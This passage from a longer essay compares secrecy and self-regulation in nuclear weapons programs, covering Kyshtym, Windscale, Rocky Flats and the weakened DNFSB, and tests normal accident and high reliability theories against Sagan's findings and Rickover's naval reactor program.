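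The United States was also in a hurry, so urgency does not explain why the harm at Mayak was so much worse. The Soviet system probably accounts for part of the difference. It could use prisoners, order workers back into a contaminated building, and leave villagers drinking from the Techa without telling them why they should stop. But the Soviet Union was also much poorer and had just lost more than 20 million people in the war. A richer dictatorship might have had enough uranium to throw away the damaged slugs and enough steel to keep its waste out of the river. No site in this comparison combined Soviet politics with American resources, so nobody can say how much politics and poverty each contributed.

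The choice of operator mattered most in the design of the plant. DuPont's spacing, shielding and spare capacity probably prevented accidents and certainly kept workers farther from the radiation, though a state enterprise could in principle have made the same choices. Neither DuPont nor its successor at Hanford, General Electric, stopped the government from exposing other people to radiation to save time or gain information. The iodine releases of 1945 and the Green Run both went ahead under a private operator, without anyone asking the people downwind.

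## Secrecy and self-regulation in the archives

People near Hanford and Mayak could not object to radioactive releases because they did not know about them. American and Soviet officials said that secrecy protected military information, but they also used it to hide accidents and embarrassing findings, sometimes from engineers who needed to know about them.

### Kyshtym, from rumor to admission

The first detailed public account of the 1957 explosion at Mayak came from Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biologist living in exile in London. His *Two decades of dissidence* (Medvedev, 1976) is mainly about how Soviet scientists turned against Khrushchev, and gives the disaster only a few paragraphs. Medvedev wrote that buried reactor waste overheated and erupted "like a violent volcano", and that winds carried the dust hundreds of miles. He also wrote that hundreds of people died, and that officials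 evacuated many villages only after people had become visibly ill.

Medvedev was wrong about several details. He dated the accident to 1958, blamed nuclear reactions in buried waste instead of a chemical explosion in a tank, and gave a death toll that is hard to reconcile with later dose estimates. But he was right that stored waste had exploded in the Urals and contaminated a large area, and that the evacuation was slow.

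Sir John Hill, the chairman of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority, dismissed the story as "rubbish." Medvedev answered by going through published Soviet research. Biologists had written many papers about strontium-90 in lakes, soil and animals without saying where they collected their samples. Medvedev showed that the contaminated areas were far too large for a deliberate experiment and gathered evidence that they lay near Mayak. In December 1976, Lev Tumerman, a scientist who had emigrated to Israel, added an eyewitness account of the region.

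The US government already knew about the accident. In November 1977, the CIA released a set of reports after a request under the Freedom of Information Act. *C.I.A. accused of hiding news of Soviet N-disaster* (The Press, 1977) reports that a citizens' group accused the agency of hiding the disaster for almost twenty years. Even the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates American civilian reactors, had to get its information from others. A 1978 NRC paper describes how an American team questioned its Soviet hosts, who said they knew nothing and that peaceful power plants had never had such accidents. The NRC then asked the Department of Energy.

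The Environment & Society Portal states that the CIA had a clear picture of the Kyshtym accident by 1960 and kept quiet to protect the young nuclear industry and avoid questions about Hanford. An internal CIA memo, *The Kyshtym Nuclear Accident* (1978), supports only part of this. In it, the acting head of scientific intelligence advised against publishing an unclassified account, because Americans were arguing about nuclear power and waste storage and the agency could "get caught in the middle." But he also dismissed most of the intelligence reports as exaggerated hearsay, and called a massive explosion in a waste store "a scientifically incredible event." The CIA knew that something serious had happened, but its scientific office was still wrong about the cause 21 years later.

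American weapons laboratories disagreed with each other too. In 1980, researchers at Oak Ridge concluded from Soviet technical papers that a major airborne release had occurred in the winter of 1957 to 1958, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *USSR nuclear accident 'confirmed'*. Soon afterwards, *Analysis of the alleged Kyshtym disaster*, a Los Alamos report written for the Department of Energy, accepted that the land was contaminated but blamed general Soviet carelessness and completely rejected a waste accident. The report was wrong about the explosion, though its explanation would have fitted the Techa River, where Mayak had deliberately dumped waste.

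Access to secret intelligence had not made the experts more reliable than a biologist using a good library. The experts may have relied too much on American experience, in which no waste tank had exploded.

On June 16, 1989, the Soviet government admitted the 1957 explosion at Mayak. Boris Nikipelov, a deputy minister in the ministry that ran Mayak, said that 2 million curies had escaped and more than 10,000 people had left their homes, but that there had been no casualties. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident* reports that the official reason for the long silence was that the accident had happened at a military plant. The admission was still incomplete, because the 2 million curies were only the part that the wind carried away, about a tenth of what the tank lost.

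### Windscale and the Green Run

Eleven days after the Kyshtym explosion, workers at Windscale, on the northwest coast of England, found one of their two plutonium reactors on fire. Neutrons push carbon atoms in graphite out of place, and the displaced atoms store energy. Operators released this energy from time to time by warming the reactor until the atoms moved back. On October 8, 1957, they heated the reactor a second time because the first heating seemed to have faded too early. Some of the fuel overheated and caught fire.

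The British government could not conceal the fire, because iodine-131 had fallen on dairy farms. The Atomic Energy Authority announced the accident within a day or so, and officials soon banned the sale of milk from about 200 square miles. Sir William Penney, who had led the development of the British bomb, finished an inquiry in less than three weeks. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan kept the full report secret and in November published a white paper with an edited account that left out much of the explanation.

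The white paper admitted that the instruments were inadequate and the organization was weak, but it also faulted the operators' judgment. Penney's full report described the operators' situation in much more detail. They had no proper manual for the heating procedure, and their thermometers were in the wrong places to find the hottest parts of the reactor. Someone who read only the white paper could blame the staff far more than someone who had read Penney's report.

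Macmillan worried mainly about the United States. The McMahon Act of 1946 barred American officials from sharing most nuclear information even with Britain, and he was trying to persuade Congress to relax it. A frank report might have convinced Congress that the British were careless. Congress relaxed the law in 1958, and the concealment may have helped. The public could not read Penney's report until January 1988. Official estimates of the fire's health effects also left out polonium-210, a highly radioactive material that the reactor made for bomb triggers, until an outside researcher drew attention to it in 1983.

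Americans learned about the Green Run, the deliberate iodine release at Hanford in 1949, after journalists and a citizens' group in Spokane pressed the Department of Energy for Hanford's old records. The department's local office released about 19,000 pages on February 27, 1986, and readers found references to the experiment. The pages also showed how much iodine Hanford had released in ordinary production, which was far more. The public reaction led to the dose reconstruction and the thyroid study, so nobody measured the possible harm to nearby residents until outsiders had seen the records.

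### How long disclosure took

Officials often announced an accident immediately but kept its most important details secret for decades, so the table gives separate disclosure lags for the event and for the main findings.

| Event | Until officials admitted it | Until the main findings were public |
|---|---|---|
| Hanford's iodine releases, 1945 | 41 years | 45 years (first dose estimates) |
| Green Run, 1949 | 36 years | 36 years or more |
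| Kyshtym explosion, 1957 | Almost 32 years | About 32 years |
| Windscale fire, 1957 | About a day | 30 years |
| Rocky Flats fire, 1957 | About a day | About 13 years (plutonium outside the plant) |
| Kelley's accident at Los Alamos, 1958 | At most about 7 weeks | About 7 weeks |
| Goldsboro bomber crash, 1961 | About a day | 52 years (the memo on the last switch) |
| Three Mile Island, 1979 (private power plant) | Same day | 7 months |
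| Chernobyl, 1986 (Soviet power plant) | 2 days | 4 months, with the reactor's design flaws played down |

The events were not chosen at random, so the table can't give an average lag for governments or companies. But it suggests that governments admitted accidents quickly when outsiders could see or measure them. A burning reactor and a crashed bomber are hard to hide, and Swedish instruments had already picked up fallout from Chernobyl when the Soviet government announced that accident. Iodine from Hanford, by contrast, was invisible, and almost nobody outside the program could measure it.

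Ownership does not explain the differences in openness well. Los Alamos belonged to the same government that hid the Green Run, yet it published a candid report on Kelley's accident within seven weeks.

### Which kind of secrecy blocked learning?

Secrecy keeps residents, voters and independent scientists from knowing about a hazard, and when it extends between sites, it also keeps insiders at one site from learning what insiders at another know.

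Secrecy between sites nearly caused a disaster in the Manhattan Project. The Army did not want workers at the Oak Ridge uranium plants to know what they were making. When the physicist Emilio Segrè visited from Los Alamos, he found that the workers did not understand how easily uranium in water could start a chain reaction. Richard Feynman, who went there to help, later recalled that large amounts of uranium were stored close together. Los Alamos insisted that Oak Ridge's staff know enough physics to work safely, and the Army relented. The workers could not have recognized a dangerous arrangement without understanding the reason for the rules, so more warning signs would not have helped much.

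Secrecy continued to keep safety information from engineers long after the war. The Pentagon did not tell Sandia about hundreds of mishaps with weapons Sandia had helped design. British engineers had to learn about graphite largely on their own because the McMahon Act restricted what the United States could share.

Kyshtym might have been a useful warning for Hanford, which added ferrocyanide to around twenty waste tanks in the 1950s to make the cesium settle. Ferrocyanide can explode when it is dry, hot and mixed with nitrate, as the acetate at Mayak did. Hanford's chemists could understand this danger without knowing about the Soviet accident, and specialists there had begun to study it before 1989, but a real explosion would have been a good reason to check the tanks decades earlier. In 1990 Congress ordered the Department of Energy to identify tanks at Hanford that might release waste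 through rising temperature or pressure. Tests eventually showed that, luckily, most of the ferrocyanide had broken down.

*Data Analysis and Physicochemical Modeling of the Radiation Accident* (Kabakchi, Putilov and Nazin, 1995) describes major radiation accidents as a unique source of information for designing safer plants. Its analysis of the Mayak tank was published more than 37 years after the tank exploded.

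Secrecy toward the public, by contrast, reduced the pressure on people who could order a change, even when others in the programs understood the hazards. Hanford's managers already knew that fuel loses its iodine-131 as it cools, and Sandia's engineers knew which weapons were dangerous. The Air Force took its short-range missiles off alert bombers only after Congress and the *Washington Post* had taken up the issue.

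Secrecy between sites did more to keep engineers from understanding hazards, while secrecy toward the public made it easier for managers to tolerate hazards they understood. The division is not complete, because outsiders such as Medvedev sometimes found things that insiders had missed or denied. Still, opening an accident database to every cleared engineer would fix only the first of these problems.

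### The case for secrecy

Some nuclear secrets were worth keeping. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. His information probably saved the Soviet program a year or two. In 2004 inspectors found that Libya had bought drawings of a Chinese warhead from the smuggling network of A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer. A country can work out the basic physics on its own, but precise dimensions and test results help it avoid expensive mistakes.

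Secrecy did not stop four countries besides the United States from testing a nuclear bomb by 1964, but it very likely slowed some of them and may have discouraged other countries with fewer scientists. Even a few years' delay can matter if governments use the time to agree on limits.

Information about accidents can also be militarily useful. If the Soviet Union had known how much iodine Hanford was releasing and how long its fuel had cooled, it could have estimated how much plutonium the United States was making. In 1945 or 1949 that was a serious reason to classify the figures. That reason was much weaker by the 1970s, when the United States had tens of thousands of weapons.

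This defense does not cover most of the concealment described above. A warning about drying waste would not have helped anyone design a bomb. Macmillan was protecting a negotiation, and the CIA official who wanted to stay silent in 1978 was trying to keep his agency out of a domestic debate. The Kelley report shows that a weapons laboratory could explain an accident in detail without revealing how its weapons worked.

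A state-run AGI project would have good reasons to protect its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and its training methods. Its incident reports would often be easier to share, although a report that explained exactly how someone defeated a safeguard could help other attackers.

### An agency that regulated itself

Secrecy made self-regulation more dangerous because outsiders could not check the results. The Atomic Energy Commission had a conflict of interest in both weapons production and civilian power. It set both the production targets and the safety rules for its weapons plants, and it licensed the civilian reactors it promoted.

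There were practical reasons for the Commission to regulate itself. In 1947 it and its contractors employed most of the people who understood reactors and plutonium, and an outside inspector would have needed access to many of the country's most closely guarded secrets. Self-regulation did not stop the Commission's laboratories from improving safety, as the changes after Kelley's death show. But the people who decided how much safety was enough would also have to explain any production targets missed because of safety measures.

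The conflict over civilian reactors became public first. At hearings that began in 1972, some of the Atomic Energy Commission's own experts doubted that emergency cooling systems would work as the agency assumed. When Congress split the agency in 1974, it separated promotion from regulation at privately owned plants but left the two roles together at most weapons sites.

The Atomic Energy Act still refers to the Secretary of Energy "as operator and regulator" of defense nuclear facilities, a phrase quoted in Sosson's slides for the Department of Energy, *Overview of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2026). The department argued for years that the main federal law on hazardous waste did not apply to its weapons plants. A federal court in Tennessee rejected that argument in 1984, in a case about the Y-12 plant.

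### Rocky Flats

Rocky Flats, northwest of Denver, made plutonium pits from 1952. Dow Chemical ran it until 1975, when Rockwell International took over. Plutonium shavings can catch fire in air without a spark, so workers handled the metal in sealed glove boxes, often filled with dry or inert gas.

On September 11, 1957, plutonium ignited in a glove box and set fire to its plastic windows. The ventilation system drew the flames into the exhaust filters, which also burned, and plutonium escaped through the stack. Firefighters eventually used water, although the water could have started a chain reaction. The authorities reported a fire but not a significant danger to the public.

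A larger fire broke out on May 11, 1969, in another plutonium building. The building contained large amounts of plastic and compressed wood fiber, which workers used as shielding against radiation. The area that burned had no automatic sprinklers, partly because of fear that water would cause a criticality accident. Firefighters again had to use water, and put out the fire before it broke through the roof. It was then one of the most expensive industrial fires in the country's history. The plant's operators had known since 1957 that burning plastic could spread a plutonium fire, but they had not removed the combustible material.

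After the 1969 fire, the chemist Edward Martell and his colleagues took soil samples outside the plant's fence and found plutonium. The Atomic Energy Commission confirmed the finding but said most of the plutonium had come from leaking waste drums, not the fire. This explanation was probably correct, and it meant the plant had contaminated its surroundings for years without telling anyone.

On June 6, 1989, agents from the FBI and the Environmental Protection Agency raided the plant to look for evidence of environmental crimes. They got inside by arranging a meeting with its managers on a pretext. The plant stopped making pits later that year and never resumed. In 1992 Rockwell pleaded guilty to ten environmental crimes and paid a fine of $18.5 million. The government prosecuted the company but no individual managers, and the Department of Energy, which had supervised Rockwell throughout,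 faced no charges.

Rocky Flats is hard to classify as a failure of either private or public management. Both contractors were large companies with experience handling dangerous materials, and the government owned the plant, set its targets and approved its safety arrangements. The investigators who finally intervened worked for agencies that had no stake in making pits.

The cost of such decisions often fell on later governments. The Department of Energy estimated its remaining cleanup liability at more than $500 billion for fiscal year 2022, most of it from the weapons program. The estimate had grown over the previous decade even though the department spent billions of dollars a year on cleanup. A manager who put waste in a temporary tank in 1950 saved time and money immediately and did not have to record the eventual cleanup cost.

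### A board that can only advise

Congress created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB) in 1988, after reports of contamination and unsafe work persuaded it that someone outside the Department of Energy should oversee the department's weapons plants. The board began work the following year. It is the only federal agency that provides independent safety oversight at these sites, according to *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), a review by GAO, Congress's audit office.

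The board has up to five members, whom the president nominates and the Senate confirms. They and their staff can inspect plants, read documents, hold hearings and send formal recommendations to the Secretary of Energy, but the board cannot fine a contractor or close a building. According to ExchangeMonitor, the Secretary must respond publicly to recommendations but does not have to comply. In 2019, for example, the board recommended better protection for workers at tritium facilities in South Carolina, and the department rejected the recommendation.

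An advisory body can still accomplish a good deal if it has access and people listen, since managers may fix a fault to avoid a public letter about it. But this influence depends on the department's cooperation. In 2018 the department issued an order that sharply limited the board's access to contractors, as Defense Daily reported. Congress later directed the department and the board to write an agreement guaranteeing access, which they completed in 2022.

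The board then lost its three-member quorum in January 2025, when Joyce Connery's retirement left it with two members, according to the DNFSB Office of the Inspector General (2025). Thomas Summers finished his second term on October 18, 2025, leaving only Patricia Lee, whose term ends in October 2027, according to Nuclear News' *DNFSB’s Summers ends board tenure, extending agency’s loss of quorum* (2025). A law passed for fiscal year 2020 contributed to the problem by preventing most members from staying after their terms expired.

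The Spokesman-Review reported that after a year without a quorum, the agency can offer little more than informal advice. The Secretary must respond publicly to a formal recommendation but does not have to follow it. In November 2026, the Arms Control Association's *Virtual Briefing* (2026) still criticized the White House for not nominating enough members.

### Less access and new rules

The Department of Energy did not refuse any of the board's written requests for information in the first half of 2025, according to DNFSB (2025). In the first half of 2026, the department explicitly denied eight requests for access. In its July report to Congress, DNFSB (2026) called its difficulties the most significant in its history.

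Several of the denials ended access that the board's staff had had for years. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department that runs the weapons complex, stopped letting them listen to a regular call on which its sites share safety lessons. It withheld weekly reports from Y-12 because it said they contained internal deliberations. It also paused a review of electrical testers at Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles nuclear weapons, while it considered whether the board had legal authority to conduct the review. Workers connect these testers to weapons, and stray current from a faulty one could be dangerous, as it could in a crash.

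The department also failed to deliver an annual report on criticality safety due on January 31, 2026. It usually explained the denials by saying that the material was internal or concerned facilities outside the board's responsibility. This had some basis, since the board has authority only over defense nuclear facilities. But the board replied that the blacked-out passages hid information it needed to judge those facilities. The dispute continued into late November, when Neugeboren (2026), in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access*, reported on the board's limited access to the Nevada site.

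All of this resembles the Pentagon's failure to report mishaps to Sandia. None of it protects secrets from foreign spies, because the board exists to handle sensitive information about weapons plants.

The department has meanwhile been rewriting its safety rules. The Los Angeles Times' *As Trump boosts nuclear power* (2026) reports that the department has dropped ALARA, a principle that required operators to keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" even below the legal limit, and that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has proposed to do the same for civilian sites. Supporters say that ALARA gave operators no fixed standard to meet and that the dose limits remain in force.

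The dose limit alone allows an American nuclear worker up to 50 millisieverts a year. Twenty years at that limit would add up to 1 sievert, which would raise the risk of dying from a solid cancer by about 29 percent (with a 95 percent interval of 3 to 58 percent), according to the estimate for French, British and American nuclear workers. Few workers come anywhere near this today, probably in part because of the principle of keeping doses as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA). Doses might not rise much without ALARA, because work in areas of high radiation is slow and expensive, which gives operators other reasons to limit exposure.

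A broader program, first called Project Velocity, had revised or canceled about 58 of the department's directives by August 2026. Its stated purpose is to free scientists and engineers from burdensome processes while maintaining safety, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Rebranded DOE initiative meant to review operation at national labs* (2026). The Arms Control Association thinks its purpose is to weaken safety rules and oversight. The number of directives doesn't show which view is right, because some old requirements may have protected nobody. But the department withheld drafts of important changes from the board, which made it difficult for the board to judge the old requirements. A bipartisan committee of New Mexico's legislature unanimously approved letters calling the rollback and the obstruction of the board an "urgent threat", according to nuclear-news' *New Mexico lawmakers warn of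 ‘urgent threat’ over federal nuclear oversight shortfalls* (2026).

The department is also extending self-regulation to private companies. It approves a group of experimental reactors under its own authority. Lyman (2026), in *Breaking News Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives*, accuses it of secretly replacing hundreds of pages of detailed requirements for these reactors with vague standards. Lyman is a longtime critic of the nuclear industry, but his complaint about secrecy is separate from his view of the standards, because even good rules are harder to trust if independent engineers see them only after they take effect.

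These changes are too recent to show up in accident statistics, and serious accidents are rare enough that several years without one would prove little. The weapons complex is also trying to make more plutonium pits. According to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), its contractors kept handling nuclear material during the government shutdown in late 2025 while most of their federal supervisors were on furlough. The board continued its inspections during the shutdown.

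## Theories of organizational accidents, tested on two nuclear navies

The Department of Energy and the US Navy jointly run Naval Reactors, the office responsible for the reactors in American warships. It writes its own safety rules and works largely in secret, much as the weapons plants did, yet it says none of its reactors has ever had an accident. The Soviet Navy built similar reactors under similar pressure and had a long series of accidents.

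Scholars have two main theories about why some organizations handle dangerous technology much better than others. Normal accident theory is the view that serious accidents are unavoidable in complex systems whose parts act on one another quickly. High reliability theory is the view that well-designed organizations can run hazardous systems with almost no accidents.

### Accidents as a property of the system

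The sociologist Charles Perrow developed normal accident theory after the accident on March 28, 1979, at Three Mile Island, a privately owned nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. The pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but someone had left their valves closed. Pressure rose in the reactor, and a relief valve opened and then stuck open. The operators believed it had closed because of a control-room light, which showed only that the valve had been sent a signal to close. Water was escaping, but one instrument made the reactor seem too full of water. The operators cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted.

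None of these faults was serious alone. Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) explains such events with two dimensions, interactive complexity and coupling. In a linear system, such as an assembly line, a fault affects the next step and everyone can see where it came from. In a complex system, parts also affect each other outside the planned sequence, and operators may not understand what is happening until later. A tightly coupled system has "no slack or buffer or give between two items" (quoted in *when accidents are normal*, an essay on the book), so a fault spreads before anyone can intervene.

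Perrow sorted industries and institutions roughly as follows:

| | Tight coupling | Loose coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Complex interactions | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, nuclear weapons | Universities, research and development firms |
| Linear interactions | Dams, railways | Assembly lines, post offices |

Only systems that are both complex and tightly coupled have what Perrow calls "normal" accidents. An encyclopedia entry titled *Normal Accidents* points out that several failures can combine unexpectedly without causing such an accident if people have enough time to solve the problem. By "normal," Perrow means that these accidents follow from the way the system is built, even if they are very rare.

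Perrow also thought that no management structure could fully solve the problem. Complex systems need people on the spot who can improvise, because procedures can't cover interactions that nobody has foreseen. Tightly coupled systems need people to carry out planned responses immediately and without argument. Training staff for one makes an organization worse at the other. He therefore wanted society to abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons, whose possible accidents he considered too terrible to accept.

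His theory is hard to test because he gave no way to measure complexity or coupling, and a plant with no accidents for thirty years might not have had its accident yet. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins has argued from an earlier incident that even the theory's main example, Three Mile Island, was an ordinary failure of management, which a better organization would have prevented. Eighteen months before Three Mile Island, the same type of valve had stuck open at a plant in Ohio, and operators there had also cut the emergency water. An engineer at the company that made both reactors wrote memos about the danger, but the warning never reached the operators in Pennsylvania.

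### What happens on a flight deck

High reliability theory began with studies of organizations that seemed to contradict Perrow's theory. Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, at the University of California, Berkeley, studied air traffic control, an electric utility and the Navy's aircraft carriers. A carrier's crew launches and lands jets within seconds of each other on a short, moving deck crowded with fuel and explosives. Many people on the deck are barely twenty, and much of the crew changes every year.

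*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) reports that authority on an aircraft carrier shifted with the pace of work. The researchers had expected to find sailors running the ship by the book, with constant formal orders. During flight operations, however, senior officers often deferred to whoever knew most about the problem, and the lowest-ranking sailor on the deck could stop a landing without asking permission. The formal hierarchy returned when the pace slowed. If this account is right, a carrier combines obedience and improvisation, which Perrow thought impossible, by switching between them as conditions change.

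The Berkeley group and others in the debate identified several conditions for high reliability. Leaders have to put safety ahead of output and fund it. The organization needs redundancy, meaning spare equipment and people who check each other's work. Decisions should move down to people close to the problem, as APSF (2003), a patient safety newsletter, also describes on Navy ships. The organization also has to learn from its mistakes and from constant drills. In one much-repeated story, a sailor on the carrier Carl Vinson reported that he had lost a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Officers diverted airborne planes to land elsewhere until someone found the tool, and the next day they commended the sailor at a ceremony.

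The evidence for the theory is weaker than its popularity suggests. The researchers chose organizations that already had good records, so it is hard to know whether the conditions they identified caused those records or were also present in organizations that failed. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later book on the subject, adds that they studied units that were not necessarily typical of the larger organizations they belonged to. Carriers also had disasters, including a fire on the Forrestal that killed 134 people in 1967 and a crash on the Nimitz that killed 14 in 1981. The Navy learned much of what the Berkeley group admired from accidents like these, but a developer whose technology could cause a catastrophe the first time it fails might not have that chance.

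### Sagan's test

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using declassified records of the US nuclear command. He chose a case that looked very favorable to high reliability theory. The command's leaders talked constantly about safety, its warning systems had backups, its crews lived under military discipline, and it had never had an accidental detonation or an accidental war. Sagan reasoned that if the problems Perrow described appeared there, they would probably appear almost anywhere.

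Much of his evidence came from the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Late on October 25, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, apparently a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm connected to other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wiring fault instead set off the alarm for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots knew there would be no drills during the crisis, so they believed war had begun. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights.

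The next day, the Air Force launched a long-range test missile from Vandenberg in California. It had planned the test before the crisis and went ahead even though it had since put nuclear warheads on other missiles at the base. On October 28, radar operators in New Jersey reported that a missile from Cuba was about to hit Florida. They had confused a satellite coming over the horizon with a simulated attack on a test tape that was running at the time. Seventeen years later, in November 1979, simulated data was again mistaken for a real attack. The organization either had not learned from the first mistake or had not applied the lesson to its new computers.

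Sagan's conclusions are closer to Perrow's view. *Limits of safety*, an abstract of his research, lists three limits on the safety of nuclear organizations. Adding safety devices often creates hidden ways for several of them to fail together, tight coupling makes one failure lead quickly to others, and members' "parochial interests" restrict what the organization learns. The third limit adds politics to Perrow's theory, since a commander who understands an accident may still prefer an explanation that protects his unit.

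La Porte replied in 1994 that Sagan had attacked a straw man. He wrote that the Berkeley group had described how a few organizations achieved good results, and had never claimed that the conditions it described would guarantee safety or that every military organization met them. He and Rochlin also thought that the two theories mostly answered different questions. The correction is fair, but it weakens high reliability theory as a reason for confidence, because if nobody can say which conditions are sufficient, an organization cannot prove that it is safe by meeting the ones the group described.

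The harder disagreement is over how to interpret near misses. Supporters of high reliability theory can say that the backups worked in 1979, and supporters of Perrow that the system almost failed in a way nobody had planned for. Sagan has good evidence that safety devices interacted unexpectedly and that the organization learned poorly. He has much weaker evidence that disaster was eventually unavoidable, because no one can tell from the files how many more safeguards would have had to fail.

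Sagan's own advice does not depend on settling this. He argues in *On the Brink*, a later review of Schlosser's book on weapons accidents, that none of the serious goals for the American arsenal requires keeping more than a thousand weapons ready for immediate launch. Taking them off alert would give people more time to discover a mistake, which in Perrow's terms would loosen the coupling.

### When a backup causes the accident

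Engineers add backups because independent devices rarely fail together. But every device also brings wires, valves and moving parts that can start trouble of their own. Suppose a plant has one emergency a year, each backup has a chance *p* of failing when needed, and each also has a chance *c* of causing an accident during the year. With *n* backups, the yearly risk is roughly *pⁿ* + *nc*. If *p* is 1 in 100 and *c* is 1 in 5,000, the result is:

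| Backups | Risk that all fail | Risk that one causes an accident | Total, per 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2 | 102 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 8 | 8 |

In this example, the second backup is very valuable, and each one after it makes the plant slightly more dangerous. The numbers are invented, but safety measures have contributed to real accidents. In 1966, part of the fuel in the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit melted after a piece of metal broke loose and blocked the flow of coolant. Designers had added the metal late in the project as a safety feature. The operators at Chernobyl were testing a safety system when their reactor exploded. The test messages that led to the American false alarm of June 1980 were also a safeguard.

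Backups also change how people behave. Two inspectors may each check less carefully because they trust each other. Managers who believe in their safeguards may take on more risk, as the Joint Chiefs did when they trusted a bomb's four separate controls.

### Why people stay silent

An organization can learn only from mistakes it hears about. If commanders punish the people who report mistakes, fewer people will report them, and the safety record will look better even if the work becomes more dangerous.

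For decades, careers in the Air Force's nuclear units could depend on inspection and test results, which gave officers a strong reason to hide faults. In the Strategic Air Command's early years, one failed inspection could end a wing commander's career. In 2014, the Air Force found that about 90 missile officers at Malmstrom in Montana had cheated on proficiency tests or known about the cheating. Officers needed only 90 percent to pass, but their commanders used perfect scores to decide on promotions. Civil aviation began encouraging people to report faults in 1976, when NASA started collecting confidential reports and the aviation regulator agreed to waive penalties for most pilots who promptly reported an unintentional violation.

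Blame suppresses more information when a program is secret. A worker who fears his supervisor might still report a problem to a journalist, a union or an outside inspector, but in a classified program he could go to prison for it. Secrecy also lets managers blame an operator without anyone checking whether the equipment or procedures were at fault, as the British government partly did after the Windscale fire.

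### How Rickover ran his reactors

Captain (later Admiral) Hyman Rickover took charge of the Navy's new nuclear power branch in August 1948, and the first nuclear submarine, the Nautilus, went to sea less than seven years later, in January 1955. Rickover was working in secret, in competition with the Soviet Union, on a technology that nobody had used on a ship, so his program was as urgent as much of the work in the weapons complex.

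Admiral Hyman Rickover personally interviewed officers who wanted to join. *Naval Nuclear Power*, an enthusiast's history, says he seated candidates in a chair with shortened front legs to see how they handled pressure. These tactics probably mattered less than the training that followed. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025) teaches operators why a procedure works as well as what to do. The wartime uranium workers at Oak Ridge at first received no such explanation. Navy operators spend 24 weeks on theory and another 24 weeks on a working reactor, then qualify again on their own ship. All officers must also pass an examination set by headquarters. By the end of 2024, more than 158,000 people had qualified.

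Rickover kept the technical decisions at his headquarters. His engineers set the standards for laboratories, shipyards and suppliers, and his representatives at each site reported to him directly, as did the captains of nuclear ships. He held positions in both the Navy and the Atomic Energy Commission, so a superior in one could not easily overrule him. Powerful friends in Congress stopped the Navy from retiring him. He stayed for more than 33 years, long enough to live with the consequences of his own designs, whereas managers of the weapons plants could usually leave their waste for someone else to deal with. An executive order of February 1982 preserved most of his powers for his successors, and each director now serves an eight-year term.

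He wanted reactors that were "simple in concept, conservatively designed, and thoroughly tested", in the words of the American Nuclear Society's *Access anywhere, anytime*. Most of them use pressurized water to cool the fuel and slow the neutrons. If the power rises, the water warms and expands, so it slows fewer neutrons and *k* falls back toward 1. The reactor can therefore absorb many disturbances without immediate action by an operator.

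The Navy also tried a reactor cooled by liquid sodium, which transfers heat very well but burns on contact with air and reacts violently with water. The Seawolf went to sea with one in 1957. The reactor leaked and was difficult to repair, and Rickover had it replaced with a pressurized-water reactor at the first refueling. The Navy was not always as cautious in disposing of reactors as in operating them. In 1959 it sank the old sodium reactor in about 9,000 feet of water in the Atlantic.

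Rickover's program supports parts of both theories. It had the emphasis on safety, the training and the attention to small errors that the Berkeley group looked for, but it kept major technical decisions in one office. It also chose simple designs that gave operators time to respond, which is roughly what Perrow would have recommended. A good record on reactors like these does not show that careful people could have safely run more complex and tightly coupled ones.

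### Who has checked the claim

The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program says "there has never been a reactor accident" in its history. DVIDS's *Texas Panhandle Native Retires as Navy Master Chief After 25 Years* (2025) reports that by August 2025 the program had operated 273 reactors for more than 7,700 reactor-years. If the program's claim is true, the 3/*n* rule puts the rate of reactor accidents below about one per 2,600 reactor-years at 95 percent confidence.

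The claim leaves out accidents in which the reactor worked as intended but the submarine was lost. The Thresher sank off New England on April 10, 1963, with 129 people aboard. A Navy inquiry concluded that a seawater pipe had probably failed and that the flooding had damaged electrical equipment. The reactor shut down automatically, and the crew could not restart it in time to drive the submarine back to the surface. The restart procedure gave priority to protecting the reactor, and Rickover's office later shortened it. The reactor's safety features may therefore have contributed to the sinking. The Scorpion sank in 1968 with 99 people aboard, for reasons that are still uncertain.

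The Navy has monitored both wrecks for radioactivity. The program's report, *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* (Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender, 2026), says that the fuel's protective coating corrodes by only a few millionths of an inch a year. It also says that all nuclear-powered ships and their bases together have released less than 0.002 curies of long-lived gamma radioactivity near shore in each of the last 55 years. The Environmental Protection Agency has done its own harbor surveys in the past, with consistent results.

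Radiation doses are also low. *Occupational Radiation Exposure from Naval Reactors' Department of Energy Facilities* (Mueller, Caskey and Tyson, 2026) reports that the program adopted a yearly limit of 5 rem in 1967, 27 years before this became the federal limit, and that nobody has received more than 2 rem in a year since 1979. These figures come from the program itself, which also says that a Johns Hopkins University study of more than 370,000 shipyard workers found no cancer risk linked to their radiation exposure.

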